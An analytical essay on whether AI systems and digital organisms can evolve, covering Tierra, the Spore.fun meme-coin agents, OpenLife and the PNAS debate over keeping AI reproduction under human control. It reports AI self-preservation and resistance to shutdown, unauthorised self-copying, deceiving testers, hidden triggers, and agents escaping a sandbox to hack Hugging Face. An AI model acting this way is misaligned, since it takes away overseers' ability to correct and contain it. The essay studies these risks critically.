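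Some novelty followed. Ray (1998), in *Functional Sensory System*, reports that the two tissues changed in size and that the organisms evolved many different rules for choosing a machine. Several times, a gene was duplicated, each tissue used its own copy, and the copies gradually diverged. Biologists consider this a main way that complex genomes evolve. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, later described the natural history of these organisms.

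But the organisms reached only one of Ray's two milestones. Specialised cells survived under natural selection, though the number of cell types did not grow beyond the original two. Ray had written both by hand and was clear that he was not studying how specialisation begins. Evolution in the network therefore preserved and elaborated on the complexity he had supplied.

Ray's larger idea was never properly tested. He had asked for thousands of computers, and the network in these experiments had about 150. Grow by Ginkgo's *the digital jungle* (2021) reports that the project faltered because the organisms reproduced so fast that bandwidth became ruinously expensive. In practice, network traffic, which Ray had planned to limit, was a bigger obstacle than any escape.

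### Ray's conditions for living with digital organisms

Ray wanted evolution to proceed freely inside the reserve, but he was among the stricter writers on how to confine it. In *Living Together*, Ray (1995) wrote that evolution is a selfish process in which each species does what it can to survive without regard for others. He concluded that people should treat freely evolving artificial entities as potentially dangerous to organic life and always confine them, at least until they understand what such entities can do. He thought digital organisms probably could not evolve on ordinary computers, but he said nobody had tested this, and his advice did not depend on it.

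He also thought confinement was not enough, because a confined organism's interests can still conflict with human ones. He wanted people to restrict the peripheral devices that an evolving process could use. His example of such a device was the nuclear arsenal in the film *Terminator 2*. A program that can only occupy memory is at worst a nuisance, but the same program might do more serious harm if it were connected to machinery.

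Ray also proposed that breeders "neuter" organisms bred for useful work before delivery, so that they could not replicate, and that customers run them where no mutations occurred. Askenazi's suicidal copiers show why both precautions matter. A limit on behaviour can evolve away in a population that is still reproducing, but not in an organism that leaves no offspring. Ray suggested translating the neutered code into ordinary machine code to speed it up. He accepted the resulting loss of the language barrier only because the product could no longer reproduce. Unbred organisms could live in "digital aquariums", without dangerous peripherals, for people to enjoy.

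Ray urged even more care with self-replicating hardware or synthetic chemistry, because these would share physical space and materials with living things. He also had no sympathy for colleagues who looked forward to artificial life replacing organic life. He wanted digital organisms to have more room but no control over anything outside it, so his proposals give little support to those who would end confinement.

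### From a larger enclosure to a public network

In later projects, the outside world instead determined which programs could afford to reproduce. An early one used Ethereum, a blockchain that can store and run programs as well as record payments. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single owner can alter it or switch it off. Running a program on Ethereum costs money, so a program needs currency much as an organism needs food.

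*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024; written in 2022) describes a program that earns its own money. It draws a branching, coloured figure from its genome and sells tokens tied to that figure. When it has enough money, it copies itself with mutations, so the copy draws a different figure. Programs with popular figures sell their tokens for more and leave more offspring. The population had reached 225 on one of Ethereum's test networks, where the currency has no real value.

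Even this program depended on people for more than money. An Ethereum program can't start an action by itself, so someone outside has to trigger it, and the designers made the program pay that person more than the trigger cost. They hoped their creature would live for itself, but they classed it as interactive evolutionary computation, the established name for systems in which people select the variants they like.

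Spore.fun went much further. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched it on 25 December 2024 and described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent was a program built around a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), with a memory, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. It ran inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. This barrier mainly protected the program from outside interference, whereas the earlier sandboxes protected the world from the programs inside them.

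According to Hu and Rong, a new agent issued its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency whose value depends mostly on attention, and posted on X to attract buyers. It paid for its computing from the proceeds. If its coin reached a total valuation of $500,000, the agent was allowed to reproduce. Its genome was a file of settings, such as how often to post and how to phrase its prompts, and its offspring received a copy with random changes. If the coin didn't reach the threshold by a deadline, for instance within fourteen days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself.

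The reproduction rule produced thirteen descendants over four generations. The first of these generations had two agents, named Adam and Eve, and the next three had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen were dead. The original agent was still alive, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

### What happened to the agents

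The most damaging attackers were "snipers", traders and automated bots that watched the wallets that paid for new launches. As soon as a child's coin appeared, they bought up the initial supply, which drove off ordinary buyers and left the child without funds. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out Generation 1, which seems to conflict with the survival of the original agent, whose children they count as Generation 2. They may be numbering launches in the first case and generations of descent in the second.

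For the next generation, the launch procedure spread the money over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Legitimate buyers complained. The third version created candidates one at a time, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published the address only when the buying looked natural. Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races in Tierra and call it rapid co-evolution. But in Tierra, resistance to parasites arose by mutation and spread by inheritance, whereas here developers patched the agents' launch procedure to counter other programmers' sniping.

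Trolls found another weakness. An agent could learn from the outside only through the replies and mentions it received, all of which it stored and drew on when it wrote new posts. Outsiders could use this to control what it produced, for example by repeating an insult until the agent repeated it too.

Adam and Eve provide the strongest case for novelty. They had identical genomes, but after about two weeks of different conversations they reacted in opposite ways to a developer's suggestion that people should contribute traits to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote a memo that set different rules for the two lines of descent. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, and most would die. Eve's would accept proposals from people and put aside fixed shares of their money. Hu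 and Rong call this "cultural speciation", though they say the posts were language-model output shaped by each agent's memory, not evidence of real intentions.

Speciation is too strong a word for this divergence. Two copies of a language model that have had different conversations will usually produce different text, and showing that doesn't require an open environment. The difference would count as evolution if it passed to the offspring and affected how many survived. Here it became a difference between lineages because Tong wrote it into the rules, and both lineages went extinct within months.

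The agents were also less independent than the hardware suggested. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, could require a verified phone number, and in April 2025 adopted a policy that let it suspend inauthentic accounts. The developers kept a kill switch. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about a release, because an agent that no machine owner could inspect still depended on companies that could cut it off. This dependence also weakens the experiment's claim to be a study of evolution in the wild. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need constant human protection live in the wild at all, or only in "a heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium".

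### Who selected the agents?

The project's rules gave people the role of spectators. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026), a review of language-model agents in artificial-life research, likewise describes the selection pressure as coming from the external environment rather than from predefined benchmarks. This view has some merit, because the developers set a price for an agent to reach but did not say how to reach it, and they could not have named the winners in advance. The traders mostly wanted to make money, so if they were breeding agents, they were doing it by what Darwin called "unconscious selection".

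A valuation of $500,000 is still a predefined benchmark. The developers chose it, as the shop with the website layouts chose sales, and they also chose the penalty for failing to meet it.

People also influenced the variation. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) reports that holders of a parent's coin voted on proposals that determined the characteristics and purpose of its children. Under Tong's later memo, only Eve's line would have accepted such proposals. Anyone who bought a coin and voted helped decide both whether the parent reproduced and what its children would be like. A dog breeder makes the same two decisions alone, while coin buyers share them with thousands of strangers.

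Spore.fun's environment was open, but its selection was still partly imposed. It resembles the Ethereum program that Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami described, in which buyers do the selecting, more than it resembles Tierra, where no program had to please anyone. Agents that depend on human attention to survive will be selected for attracting it, and their lineages will end when people lose interest. This limits what either side can learn from Spore.fun about evolution without human selectors.

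### Has more room produced lasting novelty?

Neither Network Tierra nor Spore.fun has demonstrated open-ended evolution. Network Tierra kept its specialised cells but gained no new type. Hu and Rong say the five generations of Spore.fun fell short of it, although they see its beginnings in the agents' use of memory. Five generations are far too few to tell, since Tierra also seemed to be producing novelty at first.

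The newest experiment has lasted longer but addresses a different question. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a monthly budget and would die if it used it up. The researchers removed or reversed defaults in the underlying software such as a clause against self-preservation. They report that the agents became more spontaneous and more distinct from one another, and earned a first outside income. They do not list reproduction among the results, so selection had no descendants to act on. People also created the accounts, repaired failures and added features while the experiment ran. Because of the risk of misuse, the researchers are cautious about releasing the full code of networked agents that modify themselves, a position close to Ray's.

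Better evidence is hard to get because runs in an open environment can't be replayed exactly, as Tierra's could. Hu and Rong concede that nobody can reproduce the steps by which Adam and Eve diverged, because those steps depended on chance and on what people happened to post. Spore.fun also had no control population of the same agents trading in a simulated market, so nobody can say whether contact with the outside world added anything.

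Some of the benefit may be available without opening the sandbox. Before the Tierra network ran on any volunteer's machine, Ray and a colleague, Kurt Thearling, simulated a small version of it inside a single parallel computer. That kind of variety requires memory and imagination, but no outside connection. A sandbox can also take in information from the world without sending any out. An experimenter could run one population of agents on a live market and give another, inside a sandbox, a recording of the same prices and posts, then count the heritable changes that spread in each. The recording would not react to what the agents did, so it could not reproduce an adversary like the snipers. If as many changes spread in the sandboxed population, people could get the novelty while keeping the agents confined. If fewer did, the advantage of the live market would lie in the agents' ability to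 affect the outside world and be affected in return, which is the hardest thing to allow while keeping them contained.

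## The case for keeping reproduction under human control

Ray wanted to confine digital organisms at least until people understood what they could do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, apply similar caution to the AI systems that companies are building now. Their article, which *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published on 20 April 2026, concerns AI whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The argument runs in four steps:

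1. AI systems are acquiring the properties that natural selection needs.
2. Where selection arises without human criteria, it produces selfish traits by default.
3. Such systems could become dangerous before any of them matches human intelligence.
4. People must therefore keep complete, central control over which AI systems reproduce.

### How AI could acquire the conditions for evolution

Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. Anyone can then copy the model, train it further or merge it with another, and later copies keep the changes. Some versions spread much more widely than others. In a passage Boudry quotes, the article says that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape fitness in this setting, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

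Developers also use evolution on purpose. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the article's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve the instructions people give language models. AutoML-Zero began with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. These are breeder systems, because people write the tests and run the copying.

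An ecosystem would need AI systems that reproduce without people copying them. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April article acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still did all the maintenance. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues point to two experiments that come closer. In one, AI systems replicated without explicit prompting. In the other, they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. Müller and colleagues write that these abilities did not evolve but make a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

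Evolution requires more than copying. Rana and Singh suggest asking "Can this system become a lineage?" In one of their examples, a project called Continual Harness, an AI agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. The changes last, but a single agent that changes itself is learning, as an animal does. It would start to evolve only if differently revised versions of the agent multiplied at different rates.

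If AI systems did evolve, their variation need not be random. A system could pass on useful lessons from its own experience to its descendants, or design an improvement instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, explains the article's suggestion that a language model could work out which function it needs to survive, then find code that provides it. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. The brittleness of code is therefore less reassuring, because a competent programmer's changes, unlike random ones, usually leave a program working.

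People could lose control over variation and still decide what reproduces. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this arrangement. People control which lineages grow by allocating computing resources, while the programs determine what their descendants are like. According to the paper, people can be expected to keep control of reproduction "at least initially".

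### Why selfishness would be the default

A trait is selfish, in the sense used here, if it gets its bearer copied at the expense of others, regardless of motive. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite, for example, copied itself by running its neighbours' copying code. Without a breeder to remove such traits, they spread whenever they help their bearers reproduce. According to Müller and colleagues, the dependable results are parasites, cheats and deceivers, and even a very simple system can produce them.

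Tierra's parasites support this, but they are weaker evidence about harm to people, because people had nothing at stake in Tierra. The article's argument needs another premise to connect the two. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, states that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert something people need to survive.

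The precedent on Earth is the cyanobacteria, which simply by spreading released enough oxygen to make much of the planet hostile to earlier life. But they could reach all the sunlight and water they needed, whereas a population of programs stops growing when it fills the memory available to it, as Tierra's did at 60,000 instructions. Access to resources is therefore as important as the ability to copy, because selfish replication threatens people's resources only if the programs can obtain more than people allot to them, for example by earning money or breaking into other machines.

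### Danger before human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about catastrophic AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AGI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They think a more critical milestone may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve further complexity on its own.

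The article's main example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence yet changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. The article also mentions human weak points, including the appetite for sugar, the response to the active ingredient in cannabis, and the desire for affection, which language models can already exploit.

Rabies shows that a victim's intelligence does not protect it against a specialised manipulator. But the virus acquired its one method of manipulation over a long history of selection in mammals, and it has never come close to displacing them. The example supports a claim about harm, which is all this premise strictly needs, but gives little support to the larger claim that evolving AI could replace humanity. The argument for that larger claim draws on the history of major transitions.

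### What a major transition is, and whether one has begun

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith popularised the idea of major transitions, the rare events that changed how evolution works, in a 1995 book. Brooks counts seven or eight in nearly four billion years. In one, DNA took over the storage of genetic information from RNA, a more fragile molecule that had also done much of the cell's chemical work. In another, single cells became parts of larger bodies.

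The difference between these two examples matters for AI. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that change how information is stored and passed on from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see early signs of both. Developers can now pass on changes to a model in separate pieces that can be recombined, which is a new form of heredity, and teams of agents are starting to work as units.

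The evidence about teams is limited. A team of agents is a new individual in the evolutionary sense only if whole teams reproduce and compete with other teams. A team that a user assembles for an afternoon's work and then shuts down leaves no offspring.

In this argument, past results might be a poor guide because a system that had gone through a transition might keep producing novelty where Tierra stalled. A transition could also have more serious consequences, because the new kind of individual may absorb or displace the old. Szathmáry warned that evolving AI could "replace or at least dominate humans".

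Brooks accepts most of the biology but says that present trends do not yet show a transition. Growing complexity, reorganised information and closer teamwork also occur on a smaller scale during ordinary evolution. Open Forum describes two developments that would qualify as a transition: an entirely new realm of intelligent life, or a partnership between people and machines so close that the pair became a new kind of individual. The article also makes a more cautious case than Szathmáry's warning suggests, listing self-maintenance and open-ended evolution as two thresholds that AI has not crossed.

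Brooks seems right about this, but the case for controlling reproduction doesn't depend on a major transition, because something that reproduces can become dangerous without one, as rabies did.

### Why controlled breeding could still fail

Nearly all AI evolution so far has been breeding, and the article treats breeding as the less dangerous scenario. Boudry and Friederich go further and argue that breeders can select for obedience, as they did with dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that this comparison is misleading because of both what breeders select and how they judge it.

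For thousands of years, farmers have bred cattle for milk and maize for size. Neither trait affects their ability to decide which animals or plants reproduce, so they have kept that ability. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive capacity, which the authors consider the advantage that lets people control other species. An AI system that is better at solving problems may also be better at getting round restrictions. Whether it would tend to do so is a separate question, on which Boudry disagrees with the authors entirely.

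The second difficulty is that breeders judge by the phenotype, an organism's observable traits, including its behaviour. Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems become more complex, they will "inevitably" be evaluated in the same way, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

Testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, at random. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. If people then use copies of the system a billion times, they can expect about a thousand failures.

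That calculation favors the developer, because the tests may not resemble real use. If the failure depends on a circumstance that never occurs in testing, running more of the same tests will not reveal it. According to the article, hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only under a particular condition, already persist through ordinary safety measures.

Selection can widen the gap between tests and reality, because it favours whatever passes the test. The July reply relies here on the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. The dog went on rescuing children, and getting steaks, until people realised that it was pushing the children in. They had judged the dog by the part of its behaviour that they saw. An AI agent in a boat-racing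 game similarly circled and hit the same three targets for points, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the course.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that AI is becoming opaque but points out that until recently all breeders worked without knowing any genetics, and they still produced reliable dogs for millennia. This is a fair answer to the claim that breeding by appearance can't work, but a weaker one to the worry about rare failures. If one dog in a million has a dangerous flaw, it affects the people near that dog, whereas every copy of a flawed model has the same flaw, and the copies may meet the triggering condition at the same time.

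The article's word "inevitably" is also too strong. Medieval dog breeders had no access to a dog's genes, but developers have complete access to a model's weights, though they can understand only part of what they find. The article calls for more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If that work succeeds, evaluation will no longer depend on behaviour alone.

Even if the original developer tested a model perfectly, selection would continue after release. A company might select a model for docility, but a platform might then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals might favour versions that evade filters. According to the article, this later selection can bring back traits that the original developer removed, which is the main reason for control to be centralised as well as careful.

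### Hendrycks and selection by the market

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI does not have to escape, or even copy itself, for natural selection to act on it, because competition among companies and armed forces can do the selecting. In his account, AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they will vary, each generation will resemble the last because developers reuse or imitate what worked, and some designs will spread further than others.

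Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of such evolution. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome as it fell behind, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology. People chose the browsers, and no browser copied itself, but no one person planned the outcome.

Hendrycks expects competition among AI agents to reward several undesirable traits:

- **Appearing useful.** A system can win customers by seeming more useful than it is. People also reward answers they believe to be true, so they may reward a system for repeating their mistakes.
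- **Being hard to switch off.** If one system is easy to remove and another has become essential to a business, the second is more likely to survive.
- **Weak constraints.** An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and may therefore earn more.

Hendrycks supports the generalisation from biology with the Price equation, an accounting identity for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

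*Δz̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × *Δz*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in each parent, *w* is the number of descendants the parent leaves, *Δz* is the average change in the trait from parent to descendants, and a bar marks an average over the population. The first term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second measures changes between parent and offspring, and nothing in the equation refers to genes.

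Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off, and that these leave 1.2 descendants for every one left by the others. Their share rises to about 55% in one generation and 86% in ten. But if developers retrain more than one in six of the hard-to-switch-off descendants in each generation to make them easy to switch off, the retraining outweighs the reproductive advantage and the trait declines.

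The equation therefore applies to AI, as Hendrycks says, but it can't show that selfishness will prevail. That depends on how much buyers reward selfishness and how reliably developers correct it, and both would have to be measured. The example also shows that imperfect correction can work, provided that the systems don't evolve to avoid it. The article's demand for complete control is based on the expectation that they will evolve to avoid correction.

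Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also weakens the conclusion. It covers any behaviour that spreads a system's information at others' expense, and Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. By that standard, many successful machines have been selfish. The alarming claim, that market competition will favour deception and the pursuit of power, needs more evidence than the fact that some products outsell others.

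### Where the three authors stop short

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite Hendrycks with approval, but as Boudry notes, they do not claim that AI is already undergoing the dangerous kind of Darwinian evolution. They say that current research is moving towards it. They treat selection by a company's benchmarks as breeding, whereas Hendrycks treats competition between companies as a natural force that can overwhelm the breeder's intentions. But they come close to Hendrycks's position when they describe open-weights models as an ecology and add that the conditions for going feral "are not hypothetical in decentralized settings".

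The difference affects the remedy. If the danger begins when AI reproduces without people, controlling reproduction prevents it. If the market is already selecting for harmful traits, people could approve every copy and those traits would still spread, because competition would push people to approve the copies that have them. Central control would help in that case only if whoever held it did not have to compete. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process, but he proposes many overlapping safeguards and says each has flaws. The three authors want human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

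### Which premises are matters of fact

The first three steps of the article's argument are empirical, but they differ in how well they can be tested. Researchers can test whether a given AI system copies itself, passes on changes and leaves more or fewer descendants because of them. Experiments with digital organisms provide direct evidence about whether unguided selection produces selfish traits, and less direct evidence about whether those traits would harm people. The article claims only that danger is possible before AI reaches human-level intelligence, so one clear case would confirm the claim, but no number of harmless systems could refute it.

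The fourth step follows from the other three only with a value judgement. Someone who accepted all three could still prefer partial control if complete control meant giving up too much useful technology. The reply to Boudry settles this by precaution. Because the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the reply calls planning for the worst outcomes in that range "the only acceptable action". That is a judgement about how much risk to accept for what benefit, and evolutionary biology can't supply it. Similarly, engineers can measure how developers trade usefulness against controllability, but not how much of either a society ought to give up for the other.

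Centralising control also raises the question of who should hold it. Hendrycks warns that a powerful group or a repressive government with control of advanced AI could build its own values into the technology and make them very hard to reverse. A single authority over all AI reproduction would reduce the risk of uncontrolled evolution but increase the risk of entrenching one group's values.

The argument also assumes that it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. Most people would agree, but Hendrycks quotes prominent technologists who don't. One of them, the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, thinks that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and that this is all right. Hendrycks, like Ray, rejects this view. He argues that evolution doesn't tend to produce what is good, even for the organisms that evolve. Arms races cause suffering and waste resources on both sides, and AI systems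 forced to compete endlessly might be no better off than the people they displaced.

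## The case that AI is domesticated, not wild

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete control over AI reproduction because they expect evolution to produce selfish systems by default. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI evolves and even meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfishness follows. In *The Selfish Machine?* they argue that blind selection makes creatures selfish, whereas people select AI systems to be useful and obedient. Boudry used this argument against Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter that PNAS published in July 2026. Boudry says the letter condenses the essay about multiplying brooms.

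### Why the selector matters

In the wild, an animal that protects itself and secures food leaves more offspring in almost any circumstances, so undirected selection has repeatedly favoured self-preservation. A breeder can reverse this. People kill a dog that attacks them, or at least keep it from mating, so the next generation descends from gentler dogs. Both cases involve variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.

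Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument depends on a change of meaning. To show that AI undergoes natural selection, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition, which covers selective breeding as well as blind selection in the wild. But the prediction that AI will be selfish holds only for blind selection. Hendrycks justifies ignoring this difference by saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect the definition, but say it is crucial for predicting what AI will be like.

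On their account, AI is still domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other language models and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. In a summary of the paper, Boudry adds that when a chatbot encourages suicide, or urges a journalist to leave a spouse, its company rushes to eliminate the behaviour. AI may even be easier to tame than animals were, because it has no wild ancestor whose survival instinct breeders must remove. Dog breeders had to start with wolves, and cattle and sheep still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication.

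Language models do, however, learn from text by people who want to survive and sometimes lie. Boudry answers that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story, much as it would declare its love in a romance, and that neither output reveals a motive. He may be right about motives, but an agent with access to real files can do damage by continuing such a story, and Boudry grants that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

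Hendrycks also worried that competition would push companies into selling dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, which can fail in a fairly small number of well-understood ways. It seems to me at least as important that a harmful AI system may hurt people who never bought it, whereas a plane crash kills the airline's own customers. When the victims aren't customers, the market rewards safety only as far as the law makes the seller or the buyer pay for the harm.

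### What Boudry and Friederich concede

Boudry and Friederich claim only that selfishness and a drive for dominance will not emerge in AI by default. They accept that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army that breeds AI for killing fully controls its reproduction, yet they compare the resulting AI to the American Bully XL, a dog that can endanger even its owner.

Boudry and Friederich also accept that Hendrycks's conclusion would hold if AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They would then expect the systems to develop animal-like agency and resist being switched off, which they call a grave danger to human societies. This could happen by accident or on purpose. Their example of a deliberate case is Robotic Park, a military project imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. In it, millions of robots in a walled jungle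 fight over a factory, and the winners use it to reproduce.

They doubt that very intelligent AI would be subject to blind selection even if it escaped, since it could plan its own evolution. This is a fair point about Darwinism, but it isn't very reassuring, because people would no longer be doing the planning.

Domestication also doesn't always last. Ray thought domesticated organisms would die in the wild, as bananas do. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication can limit an organism's ability to thrive in nature, but that feral populations arise anyway, sometimes to people's great frustration.

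Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably get loose at some point, through an accident or malice, and expects a long contest like the one with malware rather than the end of the world. Boudry still supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. Both sides would therefore ban release, but they disagree about how close anyone is to doing it and whether the breeding beforehand is also a concern. The three authors want control of all AI reproduction, which is much broader than a ban on release.

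### Does breeding for intelligence weaken the breeder?

According to a caption from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding cattle for milk left people in control of the cattle, but selecting AI for cognitive capacity "may erode control". Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster but have not become harder to control.

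The warning doesn't distinguish the ability to escape control from the inclination to do so. The chess example shows that skill doesn't automatically bring the inclination. It shows much less about ability, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, however strong it gets. An agent selected for writing software and operating computers, by contrast, is gaining the skills it would need to get around a restriction.

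The Price equation, which Hendrycks used to argue that selection applies to AI, can make the dispute more exact. Let *z* be how controllable a system is and *k* how capable it is. Developers favour both, with strengths *c* and *a*. The change in average controllability that selection causes in one generation is then

*Δz̄* = *a* × Cov(*k*, *z*) + *c* × Var(*z*)

If capable systems are no less controllable than others, as in Boudry's chess case, the covariance between the two traits is zero or positive and the worry disappears. If both traits are scaled to a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.3, controllability holds steady when developers select for it 0.3 times as strongly as they select for capability. If they can measure it only through a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with actual controllability, they have to select on that test 0.6 times as strongly as they select for capability.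 Nobody has established these numbers for AI. But the worry is justified only if the correlation is negative and developers don't compensate for it, and selection for intelligence alone guarantees neither.

The test is the weak point, since a system might deceive its testers. Boudry and Friederich suspect that this worry is circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For a Darwinian explanation, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that companies retrain models they catch deceiving, which makes deception a disadvantage. But retraining penalizes only the deception that companies catch. If some versions happen to behave better under test than in use, retraining on the visible failures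 can leave those versions in place, even without a prior motive to deceive.

Readers of Boudry's essay raised a more direct objection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had not evolved over generations to escape, so the incident doesn't refute the claim that selfishness comes from blind selection. But it shows that people can decide which agents exist and still lose control of what those agents do. Domestication, defined as control over reproduction, therefore protects less than the word suggests.

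### One ecology or many breeders?

Müller and colleagues say that Boudry and Friederich's critique assumes central control over copying, which open-weight models lack. Boudry replies that domestication never had central control. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking of them as breeding, and still domesticated crops and dogs. Having many breeders might be safer, because people who want different things select for different traits, which keeps any single type, such as a power-seeking one, from taking over.

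The historical point is a good one, but the argument from variety works only for traits that breeders disagree about. Dog owners wanted herders, hunters and lapdogs. Users of open models also vary in what they want, but many may prefer a version that is more capable or refuses fewer requests. When most breeders share a preference, they push most lineages in the same direction, even if they work independently.

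Boudry and Friederich also think open models are less Darwinian because developers borrow improvements from unrelated models, which tangles lines of descent and weakens selection on any one of them. Bacteria complicate this argument. As Boudry and Friederich note, they also exchange genes across lineages, and that exchange helps antibiotic resistance spread.

Biologists dispute whether control over reproduction is the right test of domestication. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. They say that domestic species came from a wider range of interactions with people, and that none of the many existing definitions reliably separates domestic populations from others. Calling open models "domesticated" therefore settles little. The safety question is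 whether anyone could stop a harmful version from spreading. A farmer who bred a vicious dog could shoot it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies. Each user controls some of the copying but nobody controls all of it, so control is lost even if a person chose every download.

### When the breeder is an adversary

One warning is that platforms and criminals could bring selfish traits back into a released model. Boudry replies that they are breeders too, only bad ones. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm came from the companies' wish for profit, not from any interest the cigarettes had in being smoked.

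The same disagreement applies to the April article's question of who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for sucrose and cannabis for its active ingredient. Boudry regards the idea that the plants controlled people as a figure of speech. The human taste for fluffy dogs already explains the poodle, even though one could equally say that its genes manipulate people by making it fluffy.

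Boudry is right that this is breeding, and the label is useful because it directs attention to the person responsible, whom the law can reach, but it doesn't protect the victims. Boudry and Friederich expect domestication to prevent selfishness as long as the breeders' criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. A criminal who keeps whichever version of a program spreads furthest and survives the most attempts to delete it has adopted the criteria of blind selection, so the distinction between breeding and blind selection nearly disappears. The program would evolve much as it would with no breeder, except that the criminal could still stop copying it. Similarly, in Robotic Park, people built the wall and the factory but left the robots to determine the winners. The safety of breeding therefore depends on what people select for, not just on their involvement.

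### How the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds agents

Both sides have applied their terms to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Because such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

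Each agent consists of a fixed language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. Only the code evolves. A run starts with one simple agent and then repeats four steps.

**Picking a parent.** The program draws a parent at random from an archive of agents, with a probability proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of test tasks the agent solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% gets about 0.047, so the program picks it roughly a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about level. High scorers breed more, but weak agents always have some chance.

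A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then rewrites its own code to implement the proposal, which produces the child.

The child is tested on ten programming tasks, and on another fifty if it does well enough. The tasks come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, or from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents go on to 200 tasks.

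The program archives any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, and discards the rest.

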